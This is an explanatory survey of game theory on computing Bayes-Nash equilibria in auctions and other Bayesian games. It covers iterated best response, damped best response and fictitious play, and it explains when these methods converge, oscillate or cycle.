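# Computing Bayes-Nash equilibria by repeated best response: iterated best response, fictitious play and Shapley's cycle

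## Bayesian games with continuous strategies

A Bayesian game models a situation in which several people each choose an action, each person's result depends on everyone's choices, and each person has information that the others lack. In a sealed-bid auction, a standard example, each bidder knows what the item is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to her rivals. The usual solution is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only her own. Economists use it to predict bids, prices and revenue. Most games of practical interest have no known formula for the equilibrium, so researchers search for it numerically. An obvious method, iterated best response, is to start with any plans, replace each one with the best reply to the others, and repeat. Fictitious play is similar, but players reply to the average of all past play.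 Both methods find equilibria quickly in some games, but in others the plans grow without limit or cycle forever.

### Types, priors and strategies

The economist John Harsanyi gave these games their modern form in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). When two sellers compete on price without knowing each other's costs, the first seller's best price depends on what she expects his costs to be, but also on what she thinks he expects hers to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by gathering everything that one player knows and the others do not into a single variable, the player's type. He supposed that chance draws all the types at the start from one joint probability distribution, now called the prior. Every player knows the prior but sees only her own type. The result is an ordinary game that begins with a chance move. This approach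 assumes that all players' beliefs come from the same prior, so two players disagree about the odds only because they have seen different things.

The running example is a first-price auction with two bidders. One item is for sale, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays what she bid. A coin toss settles ties. A bidder's type is her value v, the most she would pay for the item. The two values are independent and uniform on [0,1]. A bidder's payoff is v − b if she wins with a bid of b and zero if she loses.

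A strategy is a function s that gives an action for every type. Here it gives a bid s(v) for every value v. Truthful bidding is s(v) = v, and bidding half one's value is s(v) = v/2. The function includes bids for values the bidder does not have because her rival, who does not know her value, needs the whole function to work out his chances of winning. A strategy of this kind is pure, whereas a mixed strategy gives a probability distribution over actions for each type.

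Suppose the rival uses strategy s and his value is the random number V. A bidder with value v who bids b then has the expected payoff

(v − b) × Pr[s(V) < b],

leaving out ties, which have probability zero whenever s is strictly increasing. In a general Bayesian game the expected payoff is likewise an average over the other players' types, conditional on one's own. A best response to the others' strategies is a strategy that maximises this expected payoff at every type. The maximisation can proceed one type at a time, because what a bidder would have bid with some other value has no effect on her payoff with the value she has. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest.

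### Deriving the equilibrium bid

A bidder who bids her true value gets a payoff of zero whether she wins or loses, so she must bid less to profit. A lower bid leaves more profit if she wins but makes winning less likely. To find the balance, Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, guess the shape of the solution and then solve for it. The two bidders are in identical positions, so the guess is that both use the same strategy s, which is increasing and differentiable with s(0) = 0. The bidder with the higher value then wins.

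Now let a bidder with value v consider bidding as if her value were z. She bids s(z) and wins when the rival's value is below z, which has probability z. Her expected payoff is

g(z) = (v − s(z)) · z.

In equilibrium she must have no reason to imitate any other type, so g must have its maximum at z = v. Its derivative there must be zero:

v − (v · s(v))′ = 0.

Integrating gives v · s(v) = v²/2 plus a constant. The left side is zero at v = 0, so the constant is zero and s(v) = v/2.

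If the rival bids half his value V, a bid b between 0 and 1/2 wins whenever V < 2b, which has probability 2b. The expected payoff for a bidder with value v is then 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2, where it equals v²/2. Bidding above 1/2 is worse than bidding 1/2, which already wins for certain at a lower price. Bidding half of one's value is therefore a best response to a rival who does the same, and Roughgarden and colleagues note that this equilibrium is the only one. With n bidders, the same argument gives s(v) = v(n − 1)/n, so ten bidders each bid nine tenths of their value.

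### Approximate equilibrium

Numerical methods rarely find an exact equilibrium. The natural measure of the error is the payoff a player gives up by not switching to a better action. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. For a Bayesian game, the definition must also specify whether this gain is measured before or after the player learns her type. If it is measured after, the gain must be at most ε for each type separately, whereas if it is measured before, only the average gain over her types must be at most ε.

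If no type can gain more than ε by deviating, the average gain is also at most ε. But the average gain can be small even when some types could gain a lot. Suppose one bidder in the uniform auction bids v/2, and the other does the same except that she bids zero when her value is above 0.99. With a value of 1, she gets zero instead of an expected payoff of 1/2. Values above 0.99 have probability 0.01, so her average loss is only about 0.005, some 3% of her average equilibrium payoff. The other bidder's average gain from adjusting to this change is even smaller. The profile is therefore a 0.005-equilibrium on average, but ε is 0.5 for the highest type.

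Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, argue for the per-type version in auctions, because a real bidder knows her value when she bids. They observe that the average version often results from a modelling shortcut. If a strategy is a single number by which the bidder multiplies every value, she has to choose that number for all her types at once. They accept that the average can be the right measure in a long session of poker, where a player wants the largest total over many hands and may sensibly play some hands at a loss to avoid revealing what she holds.

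### Why formulas are rare

The derivation of v/2 depended on symmetry. Because both bidders used the same increasing strategy, the higher value won, and the chance of winning with value v was simply v, whatever the strategy turned out to be. When the bidders' values come from different distributions, that shortcut is gone. Write x₁(b) and x₂(b) for the values at which bidders 1 and 2 bid b, and F₁ and F₂ for their cumulative distributions, so that F₂(x) is the probability that bidder 2's value is at most x. Bidder 1 with value v maximises (v − b) · F₂(x₂(b)). Setting the derivative to zero at v = x₁(b) gives

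(x₁(b) − b) · d/db F₂(x₂(b)) = F₂(x₂(b)),

and bidder 2 has the mirror image. Each equation contains both unknown functions. *The averaging principle* (2012) sets out the same contrast for any number of bidders: one ordinary differential equation when all are alike, a system of them when they differ. Solving the system numerically is awkward too, since, as *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) reports, its solutions are unstable near the boundary. At the bottom of the range x₁(b) − b and F₂(x₂(b)) both shrink to zero, and the slope the solver needs is a ratio of the two.

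William Vickrey, whose 1961 article began the theory of auctions, found one asymmetric case that does have a formula. Bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1] and bidder 2's on [0,2]. The equilibrium, as Roughgarden and colleagues give it, is

s₁(v₁) = (4/(3v₁)) · (1 − √(1 − 3v₁²/4)),
s₂(v₂) = (4/(3v₂)) · (√(1 + 3v₂²/4) − 1).

Both bidders bid between 0 and 2/3, and the weaker one bids more than the stronger one would at the same value. With a value of 0.9, bidder 1 bids about 0.55. Bidder 2, with a value of 1.2, bids about 0.49 and loses, although the item is worth more to him. A small change in the set-up has replaced a straight-line bid function with two curves that involve square roots, and most other pairs of distributions have no closed-form solution.

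Correlation between values causes difficulty at an earlier step, because a bidder's own value is then evidence about her rival's, so each type faces a different distribution of rival bids. In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber found a formula for symmetric bidders whose values are affiliated, meaning roughly that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025) state in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* that such formulas do not exist outside symmetric settings. They also prove that when correlated values and bids come from finite lists, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

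Strategies are more complex in a combinatorial auction, which sells several items together and lets bidders bid on bundles, because each strategy maps a list of values to a list of bids. Bosshard and colleagues count only a few analytical solutions, all for small cases such as an auction where two local bidders want one item each and a global bidder wants both.

Even the symmetric auction has no general equilibrium formula when bids must come from a finite list, as monetary bids do. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, give the first efficient algorithm for this case. Its approximation guarantee ε holds for every value, and its running time is polynomial in log(1/ε). The algorithm uses binary search to find the equilibrium payoff of a bidder with the highest possible value, then builds the rest of the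 strategy downwards from there, rather than iterating best responses. It requires all values to be drawn independently from the same distribution. For bidders who differ, the earlier approximation algorithms that the paper reviews are efficient only when ε and the number of bidders are both fixed.

### What a continuum of actions changes

A strategy is a table of numbers in a game with finitely many types and actions, but in the uniform auction it is a curve. An equilibrium is a pair of such curves, which a computer has to approximate, for instance by straight segments.

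One can instead put values and bids on a grid and solve the finite game, but this can distort equilibria or add ones that the continuous game does not have. Reeves and Wellman (2004), in *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, tried this on the two-bidder auction with whole-number values and bids from 0 to 8. The exact equilibrium of the finite game was near v/2 but lopsided, with a bidder bidding 3 at value 7 and also, most of the time, at value 8. They then kept the values continuous and let each bidder choose one multiplier w for the strategy s(v) = wv. If w can be any number in [0,1], the only equilibrium is w = 0.5. On a grid with steps of 0.05, w = 0.45 is also an equilibrium.

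An equilibrium is also no longer guaranteed to exist. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists when each player has finitely many pure strategies. This covers a Bayesian game with finitely many types and actions, but not one in which a bidder can choose any function from [0,1] to [0,1]. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the result to infinite strategy sets that are compact, provided that payoffs are continuous. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, and payoffs are continuous if a small change in anyone's action changes them only a little.

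Both conditions matter. Ganzfried (2020), in *Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash equilibrium in Continuous Games*, gives a game with unbounded strategies that has no equilibrium. Two players each write down a number, and the larger number wins. A player whose rival spreads probability over all the positive integers does not even have a best response, because for every number some larger one does better. A jump in payoff can also leave a player without a best response, because the payoff may rise towards a level that no action attains.

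The first-price auction has such jumps, so Glicksberg's theorem does not settle it. Bayesian games are also harder because the set of all functions from types to actions is not compact under the usual measures of distance between functions, even if every action lies in [0,1]. Nondecreasing functions are much easier to work with, and Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, uses them. She assumes that, when the others use nondecreasing strategies, a player who prefers a higher action to a lower one at some type still prefers it at every higher type. With finitely many actions, a nondecreasing strategy is a step function, so a list of the types at which it jumps describes it. Athey finds an equilibrium among these lists, then lets the action set grow finer and shows that the step functions have a limit. For auctions, she needs an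 extra argument to rule out discontinuities in that limit, and with it she obtains pure equilibria in first-price auctions whose bidders differ. Reny, in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, extends the result to more general compact action sets, including those of some auctions for multiple units.

### Equilibrium as a fixed point

Nash's proof uses the same idea as the numerical method. In his terms, one profile of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the others' strategies in the second. The best-response map takes each profile to the set of profiles that counter it. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself, so it is a fixed point of this map. Nash showed that one exists using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps. In the uniform auction, the map takes one pair of bidding curves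 to another, and it takes the pair in which both bidders bid v/2 to itself.

Reeves and Wellman see in this description of equilibrium an obvious algorithm, which is to choose any starting profile and apply the map repeatedly until the profile stops changing. The auction reaches equilibrium in one round if it starts from truthful bidding. Against a rival who bids his value, a bid of b wins with probability b, so the expected payoff is (v − b) · b and the best bid is v/2. The existence theorems do not guarantee that the algorithm converges in other games. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not give a way to reach it, and repeating a map can lead away from its fixed point. For example, the map that sends x to −2x has only one fixed point, at zero, but starting from 1 it produces −2, 4, −8 and so on.

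## Computing a best response and repeating it

In each round of iterated best response, a program replaces the players' strategies with best responses and checks whether any player could still gain much by changing strategy. If so, it runs another round. In auctions, the usual starting point is truthful bidding, which is easy to write down however complicated the auction is. Reeves and Wellman trace the method to Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 book on the theory of wealth.

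The check takes little extra computation. Once the program has a best response, it can compare that response's payoff with the current strategy's payoff. The difference is the gain from deviating. Bosshard and colleagues stop when this gain is at most ε for every type they check. Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, start from truthful bidding, run five rounds and keep the last strategy.

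The error in a bid can be much larger than the gain from correcting it. In the uniform auction, against a rival who bids half his value, a bid of b (up to 1/2) earns 2(b − v/2)² less than the best bid. Any bid within about 0.002 of v/2 therefore passes a test with ε = 0.00001.

### The two-bidder auction by hand

Suppose the rival bids αV, where V is his value and α is some positive number. A bid b between 0 and α wins when αV < b, which has probability b/α (for α = 1 this is the truthful rival). The expected payoff for a bidder with value v is

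(v − b) · b/α.

The factor 1/α rescales this payoff without moving its peak, which is at b = v/2. A bid of α already wins for certain, so bidding more only raises the price. The best response is therefore

min(v/2, α).

Since v/2 never exceeds 1/2, the cap has no effect when α is at least 1/2. This is why starting from truthful bids led to the equilibrium in one round, and starting from bids of ten times one's value would do the same. The second round returns v/2 again, so the gain is zero and the program stops. When α is below 1/2, the cap makes all the high-value bidders bid exactly α, and the next round has no exact best response. *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, Reeves's 2005 doctoral thesis, gives the best response with n bidders as min((n − 1)v/n, α).

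Other starts take longer. If the rival bids mV + c with c positive, the payoff is (v − b)(b − c)/m, which peaks at b = (v + c)/2. The slope is right after one round, but the intercept only halves: v/2 + c/2, then v/2 + c/4, and so on. After ten rounds it has shrunk by a factor of 1,024, which agrees with the report by Reeves and Wellman that such starts come within 0.001 of equilibrium in ten iterations. (This assumes that m is large enough for the cap to stay out of the way. It also assumes that bidders with values below c, for whom every losing bid is equally good, bid along the same line.)

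### Updating together or in turn

The players can all update at once, each responding to the previous round, or they can take turns, each responding to the latest strategies of the others. The first scheme corresponds to the Jacobi method for solving equations, and the second to the Gauss-Seidel method. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) covers both with one definition, which gives each player her own list of update times.

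Whether the players update at the same time or one at a time can decide whether the method works. Suppose two people walk towards each other and each wants to pick the side that lets them pass. If they start out blocking each other and both switch sides every time, they block each other forever. If only one switches, they pass.

In a two-player game, simultaneous updating amounts to two separate runs of turn-taking, because player 1's strategy in round 3 depends only on player 2's in round 2, which depends only on player 1's in round 1. Suppose simultaneous updating ends up alternating between the profiles (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂). Then b₁ is a best response to a₂, and a₂ is a best response to b₁, so (b₁, a₂) is an equilibrium. By the same argument, so is (a₁, b₂). A cycle of length two therefore gives equilibria, even though the program never settles at one.

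With more players, the effect of move order is less obvious. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) describes a game in which players who take turns reach an equilibrium in any order, as long as everyone eventually gets a turn, while simultaneous updating can fail. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, studied turn-taking in large finite games with random payoffs. Players moving in a fixed rotation reached a pure equilibrium in a vanishingly small fraction of games, but players moving in a random order reached one in almost all games that had one. How players choose a new action can matter too. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) cites a result that, in two-player games with many actions, players who switch to any better action reliably reach an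 equilibrium if there is one, whereas players who always take the best action tend to cycle.

These results concern finite games and pure strategies, so they do not carry over directly to bidding curves. For some games with continuous strategies, *Best-response algorithms for a class of monotone Nash equilibrium problems* (2023) gives a condition under which the players converge to the unique equilibrium no matter which players update in each round.

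### Representing a strategy with finitely many numbers

One way to represent a best response on a computer is to find the best action at each type on a grid and connect these points with straight lines. Bosshard and colleagues do this with 160 evenly spaced values in their smaller test auctions. At each value they search over all possible bids by trying one bid on either side of the best so far, both at the same distance from it. They move if one is better and shorten the distance if neither is. They later use only 40 values, starting with ten and adding the rest where the best-response curve bends most.

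Bids between grid points are interpolated, so they could be poor even if every grid point passes the stopping test. To check, Bosshard and colleagues recompute best responses at 1,000 values after the search. When values are independent, they can also obtain a guarantee by turning the strategy into a step function. A given bid then earns a bidder at least as much when her value is higher. So for any value between two neighbouring grid points, the best possible payoff is at most the best payoff at the upper point, and the step's bid earns at least what it earns at the lower point. The most she could gain by changing her bid is the difference between these two bounds.

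*Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) also gives some theoretical support for using grids of types. It considers games with finitely many actions in which the payoffs and the prior vary continuously with the types. It shows that one can choose finite games on ever finer grids of types whose equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original game. The convergence is weak, so it holds for averages over ranges of types but may not hold at each type.

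A second approach is to restrict strategies to a family with a few parameters, such as "bid k times your value". The search for a function becomes a search for one number, the k with the highest payoff averaged over the bidder's own values. Against a rival who bids αV, bidding kv earns k(1 − k)/(3α) on average when k is at most α, so for α of at least 1/2 the best line is v/2, the same as the unrestricted best response. Against a rival who bids 0.4V, the payoff formula in *Generating Trading Agent Strategies* gives a best line of about 0.44v, while the unrestricted best response is min(v/2, 0.4). Bidders who follow the line bid too little when their values are low and too much when their values are highest, and these errors can carry over into the equilibrium that the iteration finds.

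Vorobeychik and Wellman compared two ways of choosing from such a family, in their case all straight lines. The direct method searches for the slope and intercept with the highest average payoff. The regression method draws some types at random, finds a good action for each, and fits a line through the results. In two-bidder first-price auctions where the true best response was a line, regression did better. When they added a reserve price (a minimum bid), the true best response was no longer a line, and the direct method did much better. They explain the difference by noting that the direct method searches for the most profitable line, while regression assumes that a line fits the best response well.

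### Estimating the payoff by sampling

Computing a best response requires the expected payoff of a given action at a given type, which is an integral over everyone else's types. In large auctions that integral has many dimensions, and the usual approach is to estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. The program draws the other players' types from the prior (conditional on the player's own type, if types are correlated), applies their current strategies to get their actions, and computes the player's payoff. It repeats this many times and averages the payoffs.

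The noise in that average is a serious problem because the program has to compare actions that are nearly equally good. In the uniform auction, a bidder with value 0.8 facing a rival who bids half his own value earns 0.32 on average by bidding 0.40 and 0.3198 by bidding 0.41. With 10,000 independent draws for each bid, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.0022, roughly ten times the true difference. If the program uses the same 10,000 rival values for both bids, the standard error falls to about 0.0006, because the two bids give nearly the same result on most draws. Matching that precision with independent draws would take about 15 times as many samples.

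Bosshard and colleagues found this technique, known as common random numbers, very effective. With ordinary random draws, their algorithm failed to reach ε = 0.00001 even with 200,000 samples per estimate. It succeeded with quasi-random numbers, which cover the space of types more evenly. Adding common random numbers cut the number of samples needed to 10,000 and made the computation almost 29 times faster. They point out that noise is especially harmful in an iterative method because an error in one round's best response distorts the next round's problem. Because ε depends on the worst type, a finer grid without more samples can make convergence worse.

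When the payoff is also averaged over the player's own types, part of the noise comes from whether the player happens to draw a high or low value. *Generating Trading Agent Strategies* describes a correction that subtracts an estimate of how much the player's own value affected each sampled payoff. In a four-bidder first-price auction, a simple linear estimate reduced the variance by 41%.

### Exact best responses in piecewise linear games

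For some games no sampling or grid is necessary. Reeves and Wellman consider two players whose types are single numbers with piecewise uniform distributions, meaning that the density is constant on each of finitely many intervals. A player with type t who takes action a, against a rival with type t′ and action a′, receives

θt + ρa + θ′t′ + ρ′a′ + φ.

The five coefficients can change when a + γa′ crosses one of a finite number of thresholds. In the first-price auction, γ is −1 and the only threshold is zero. The payoff is t − a if a − a′ is positive, zero if it is negative, and half of t − a in a tie.

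Suppose the rival's strategy is piecewise linear, and take one straight piece and one set of payoff coefficients. The rival types on that piece for which those coefficients apply form an interval whose ends are fixed or move linearly with a. Since the density is constant, the probability of the interval and the average rival type within it are both linear in a. Multiplying the payoff by the probability gives an expression that is quadratic in a and linear in t. Adding these expressions gives an expected payoff that is quadratic in a between finitely many breakpoints, which do not depend on t.

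The best action must be at a breakpoint, which is a constant, or at a point where the derivative is zero. The derivative is linear in a and t, so that point is a linear function of t. This leaves finitely many candidates, each linear in t, and for each t the program picks the one with the highest payoff. The payoff from each candidate is at most quadratic in t, so the best candidate can change only finitely many times. The best response is therefore piecewise linear, if it exists. In the auction against a rival who bids αV, the candidates that matter are v/2 and α, and the better of the two is min(v/2, α).

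Reeves and Wellman also give an upper limit on the number of pieces, but their argument for it has a gap. The best response is the action that gives the largest payoff, and it can be concave, as min(v/2, α) is. They treat it as the largest of several linear functions, which would make it convex. The piecewise linear form does not depend on this step. Even if the limit is correct, it allows the number of pieces to grow about fourfold per round in an auction, so it does not guarantee that many rounds can be computed quickly.

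The advantage of the method is that it is exact. According to *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, the program calculates with fractions, so there is no rounding error. It solved the continuous first-price auction in a fraction of a second, while the general solver Gambit took 90 minutes on the version with nine values and nine bids. Reeves and Wellman then iterated it on several games:

| Game | Start | Result | Rounds |
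|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, values uniform on [0,1] | truthful | v/2 | 1 |
| Shared-good auction, values uniform on [A,B] | truthful | (2v + A)/3 | 1 |
| Bargaining, values and costs uniform on [0,1] | truthful | seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4, buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 | several, to within 0.001 |
| Second-price auction with spite k | various | (v + k)/(1 + k) | several |
| Supply chain | hand-written strategy | cycle of length two | never settles |

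In the shared-good auction, two joint owners bid for sole ownership, and the higher bidder pays half of her bid to the other owner. In the bargaining game, if the offer is higher than the ask, trade takes place at the midpoint between them. The slopes in the bargaining game are correct after one round, and each later round cuts the error in the intercepts to a third of its previous size. Each spiteful bidder puts weight k on reducing the rival's profit and 1 − k on her own profit.

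Iterated best response did not converge in the supply-chain game. Two producers must both take part to make a good for which a consumer will pay v. Each has a private cost, uniform on [0,1], and names a price. If the two prices add up to at most v, each producer receives her price, and otherwise there is no sale. Reeves and Wellman set v to about 1.55 and started both producers from a strategy that earlier researchers had written by hand. The program ended up alternating between two strategies. In one, a producer asks for 0.75 if her cost is no higher than that, and otherwise asks for v, which rules out a sale. In the other, she asks for v − 0.75, about 0.80, if her cost is no higher than that, and otherwise asks for v.

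Since this is a cycle of length two in a two-player game, it gives an equilibrium in which one producer uses the first strategy and the other uses the second. Any other division of v works just as well, so the split of 0.75 and 0.80 is not special. For v between 3/2 and 3, Reeves and Wellman derived by hand another equilibrium, in which both producers use the same strategy. Each asks for 2v/3 − 1/2 if its cost t is at most 2v/3 − 1, and for t/2 + v/3 otherwise. Their program confirmed this equilibrium by returning the same strategy when they entered it as the start, but had not found it by iterating.

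### Why a limit is an equilibrium

If the strategies do settle, continuity is enough to show that they have settled on an equilibrium. Let xₖ and yₖ be the two players' strategies after round k, and suppose that they converge to x* and y*. Player 1's strategy in round k + 1 is a best response to yₖ, so for every alternative strategy r

U₁(xₖ₊₁, yₖ) ≥ U₁(r, yₖ),

where U₁ is her expected payoff. Now let k grow. If U₁ is continuous, both sides converge and

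U₁(x*, y*) ≥ U₁(r, y*).

So x* is a best response to y*, and the same argument works for player 2. In a Bayesian game, it applies to each type separately. Nie, Tang and Xu (2020), in *The Gauss-Seidel Method for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems of Polynomials*, use continuity in the same way for players who take turns.

The proof fails without continuity. Suppose each player's best response is half the rival's action if that action is positive, but 1 if it is zero. If both players start at 1, their actions halve each round and converge to zero, but zero is not a best response to zero. Payoffs in a first-price auction are discontinuous at ties, so the proof needs a further condition there. For example, it is enough that the limiting strategies are strictly increasing, because ties then have probability zero.

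The whole sequence must also converge. In the supply chain, every second round gives the same strategy, but that strategy is not a best response to itself. A program that averages over rounds takes smaller and smaller steps whether or not it is near an equilibrium, so small steps alone are not evidence of convergence.

The proof does not guarantee that the strategies settle. Nie and colleagues give an example in which player 1 chooses the smallest x₁ that is at least x₂, and player 2 minimises x₁x₂ subject to x₁² + x₂² = 2. If the players start from (1, 1) and take turns, they alternate between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) forever. That game has no equilibrium, but iteration can also fail in games that have one. Vorobeychik and Wellman say the known convergence guarantees rest on very restrictive assumptions, and Reeves and Wellman left open which games in their class iteration can solve.

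## Damped best response and fictitious play

Iterated best response throws away the current strategies in every round. Damped best response and fictitious play keep part of them. If xₜ is the current profile of strategies and BR(xₜ) is the best response to it, both methods use the update

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − wₜ) · xₜ + wₜ · BR(xₜ).

The update weight wₜ is the share of the next strategy that comes from the new best response. A weight of 1 gives iterated best response. A constant weight between 0 and 1 gives damped best response, and wₜ = 1/(t + 1), with t starting at 1, gives fictitious play.

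With a constant weight, old rounds fade exponentially. The latest best response has weight w, the one before it w(1 − w), the one before that w(1 − w)², and so on. For w = 0.25 these shares are 25%, 19% and 14%, and a best response from ten rounds earlier than the latest counts for 1.4%. With wₜ = 1/(t + 1), nothing fades:

xₜ = (x₁ + BR(x₁) + … + BR(xₜ₋₁))/t.

Fictitious play gives the arbitrary starting strategy as much weight as the latest best response, which can make it slow. In the uniform auction with truthful starting bids, the best response is v/2 in every round, so iterated best response needs only one update. After ten updates, damping with w = 0.5 leaves the bids v/2,048 too high, while fictitious play leaves them v/22 too high. Fictitious play needs 1,023 updates to get as close as damping does in ten.

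Averaging helps in games where a full step overshoots the equilibrium. In some games with unbounded strategies, damped steps converge to the equilibrium even though full steps move ever farther from it. Bosshard and colleagues use a weight of w = 0.5 as their baseline in combinatorial auctions. They explain that a high weight can make the strategies oscillate around the solution, while a low one slows progress when they are still far from it. They also try a weight that adapts to the remaining gain from deviating.

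### Brown's method

George W. Brown devised fictitious play to compute the value of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The value is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee with the right mixed strategy. His *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949) presented systems of differential equations whose steady states solve such games, along with related difference equations for digital computers. The name "fictitious play" comes from his 1951 article.

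In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show each side with probability 1/2. If both start with heads, iterated best response goes through all four pairs of actions, one per round, and then starts again. In fictitious play, each player responds to how often the other has shown each side so far. If an indifferent player repeats her last action, the players go through the same four pairs in the same order but stay longer at each one: 1 round, then 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. They never stop switching, but the frequency of each action approaches 1/2. After 100 rounds, player 1 has shown tails 45 times and player 2 has shown it 55 times.

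Julia Robinson's *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) proves that Brown's fictitious play solves every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The method can fail in other games, such as the 3×3 game that Shapley published in 1964.

Damped best response with a constant weight w cannot converge in matching pennies. When player 1's probability of tails is near 1/2, her best response is still always to play heads or always to play tails, so each update moves the probability by about w/2, or 0.125 when w = 0.25. The steps can shrink to zero only if the weight does.

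In most modern descriptions of fictitious play, the players update at the same time. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had them take turns. Robinson proved her result for both versions. Shapley chose simultaneous updating for simplicity, and Berger finds that the alternating version gradually disappeared from the literature.

Economists also treat fictitious play as a theory of learning, in which a player believes that her opponent draws each action from a fixed distribution and estimates that distribution from past play. One can compute an equilibrium without this interpretation. In *CorleoneGame*, Sager, Plate and colleagues (2026) compute equilibria of 25 biological games by letting the players best-respond in turn, and they warn that the rounds do not model learning or evolution.

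### The continuous-time version

Subtracting xₜ from both sides of the update gives

xₜ₊₁ − xₜ = wₜ · (BR(xₜ) − xₜ).

If each round takes wₜ units of time and the rounds become very short, this turns into

dx/dt ∈ BR(x) − x.

The formula uses ∈ instead of an equals sign because there may be several best responses. It defines the best-response dynamics, which Berger also traces to Brown's 1949 report. While the best response stays at one strategy b, the path runs straight towards b, and the remaining distance shrinks like e^(−t). When the best response changes, the path turns towards the new one.

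*Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026) joins eight such straight pieces into a path that returns to its starting point. The players in that example do not maximise expected payoff.

On this clock, t rounds of fictitious play take about ln t units of time, because the weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to roughly that. A distance that shrinks like e^(−time) therefore shrinks like 1/t in the number of rounds, as it does in the auction with truthful starting bids.

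Fictitious play can converge more slowly in discrete rounds than in continuous time when the best response keeps changing. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) notes a large gap in speed between the two versions and gives 1/t as the rate in continuous time. In matching pennies with discrete rounds, the largest error in the frequencies falls only like 1/√t. By round 91, player 1 has shown tails in 40% of rounds, an error of about 0.10. The players react to a change in the frequencies only in the next round, and each delay pushes the frequencies a little farther from 1/2 than they would go in continuous time.

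The differential form also helps to analyse methods that only approximate best responses. *Generalised weakened fictitious play* (2006) uses it to show that a large class of these methods converges in games where fictitious play is guaranteed to converge. *DiffFP* (2025) relies on this framework for games with continuous actions, where it approximates each best response by reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training.

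### Averaging distributions or averaging bids

The update formula adds two strategies together, which can mean two different things. Suppose a rival bid 0 in one round and 1 in the next. Averaging the distributions of play gives a mixed strategy that bids 0 or 1 with equal chance. Averaging the bids gives a pure strategy that always bids 1/2. These are different opponents. A bidder with value 0.8 in a first-price auction has these expected payoffs:

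| Her bid | Rival bids 0 or 1 with equal chance | Rival always bids 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.395 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.145 | 0.29 |

The low bid is better against the mixed strategy and the high bid is better against the pure one.

Brown's method averages distributions. With private information, it does so separately for each type, so that after two rounds with strategies s₁ and s₂ the average strategy bids s₁(v) or s₂(v) with equal chance. Bosshard and colleagues average the bids at each value instead:

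s(v) ← (1 − w) · s(v) + w · BR(v).

This keeps every strategy pure, and the program needs to store only one bidding curve per player. But it cannot find an equilibrium that requires mixing, and it is undefined in matching pennies because there is no action halfway between heads and tails.

The two kinds of averaging lead to the same best responses when a player's expected payoff depends only on the mean of the others' actions. Suppose two firms produce quantities q and Q at no cost and sell them at a price of 2 − q − Q. The first firm's profit is q(2 − q − Q). If Q is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the firm's expected profit is q(1.5 − q), the same as if Q were always 1/2, so its best quantity is 0.75 either way. With private information, it is enough that the payoff is linear in the rival's action for every pair of types. From the same start, both kinds of averaging then produce the same sequence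 of best responses, though one gives a mixture of past quantities and the other gives the mean of that mixture.

A first-price auction lacks this property because the payoff jumps when the rival's bid passes one's own. The two kinds of averaging can still agree by coincidence. For example, if play in the uniform auction starts from truthful bids, averaging distributions gives a rival who bids truthfully with a small probability and bids v/2 otherwise. For bids up to 1/2, the chance of beating that rival is proportional to the bid, so the best response is again v/2.

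A program that averages distributions can also reach a pure equilibrium. When values are independent, each bidder cares only about the distribution of her rivals' bids, not about which value led to which bid. Against a given distribution, she usually has one best bid for each value. If the averaged distributions and the best bids both converge, the best bids produce the same distributions they respond to, so they form an equilibrium and no bidder has to randomise.

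### What auction papers call fictitious play

Some papers on auctions use the name "fictitious play" for methods that respond only to the rivals' current strategies. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study auctions in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. Their program starts from truthful bids and averages the bids themselves, giving the new best response a weight of 1 in the first round and 0.25 afterwards. They call this a damped form of fictitious play because each bid is a weighted average of past best responses, but in the terms used here it is damped best response.

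*A heuristic for estimating Nash equilibria in first-price auctions with correlated values* (2021) calls one earlier method "fictitious bidding" and describes it only as similar to fictitious play. Reeves and Wellman distinguish the terms and define fictitious play as a best response to a mixture of all earlier strategies, weighted by how often each has occurred.

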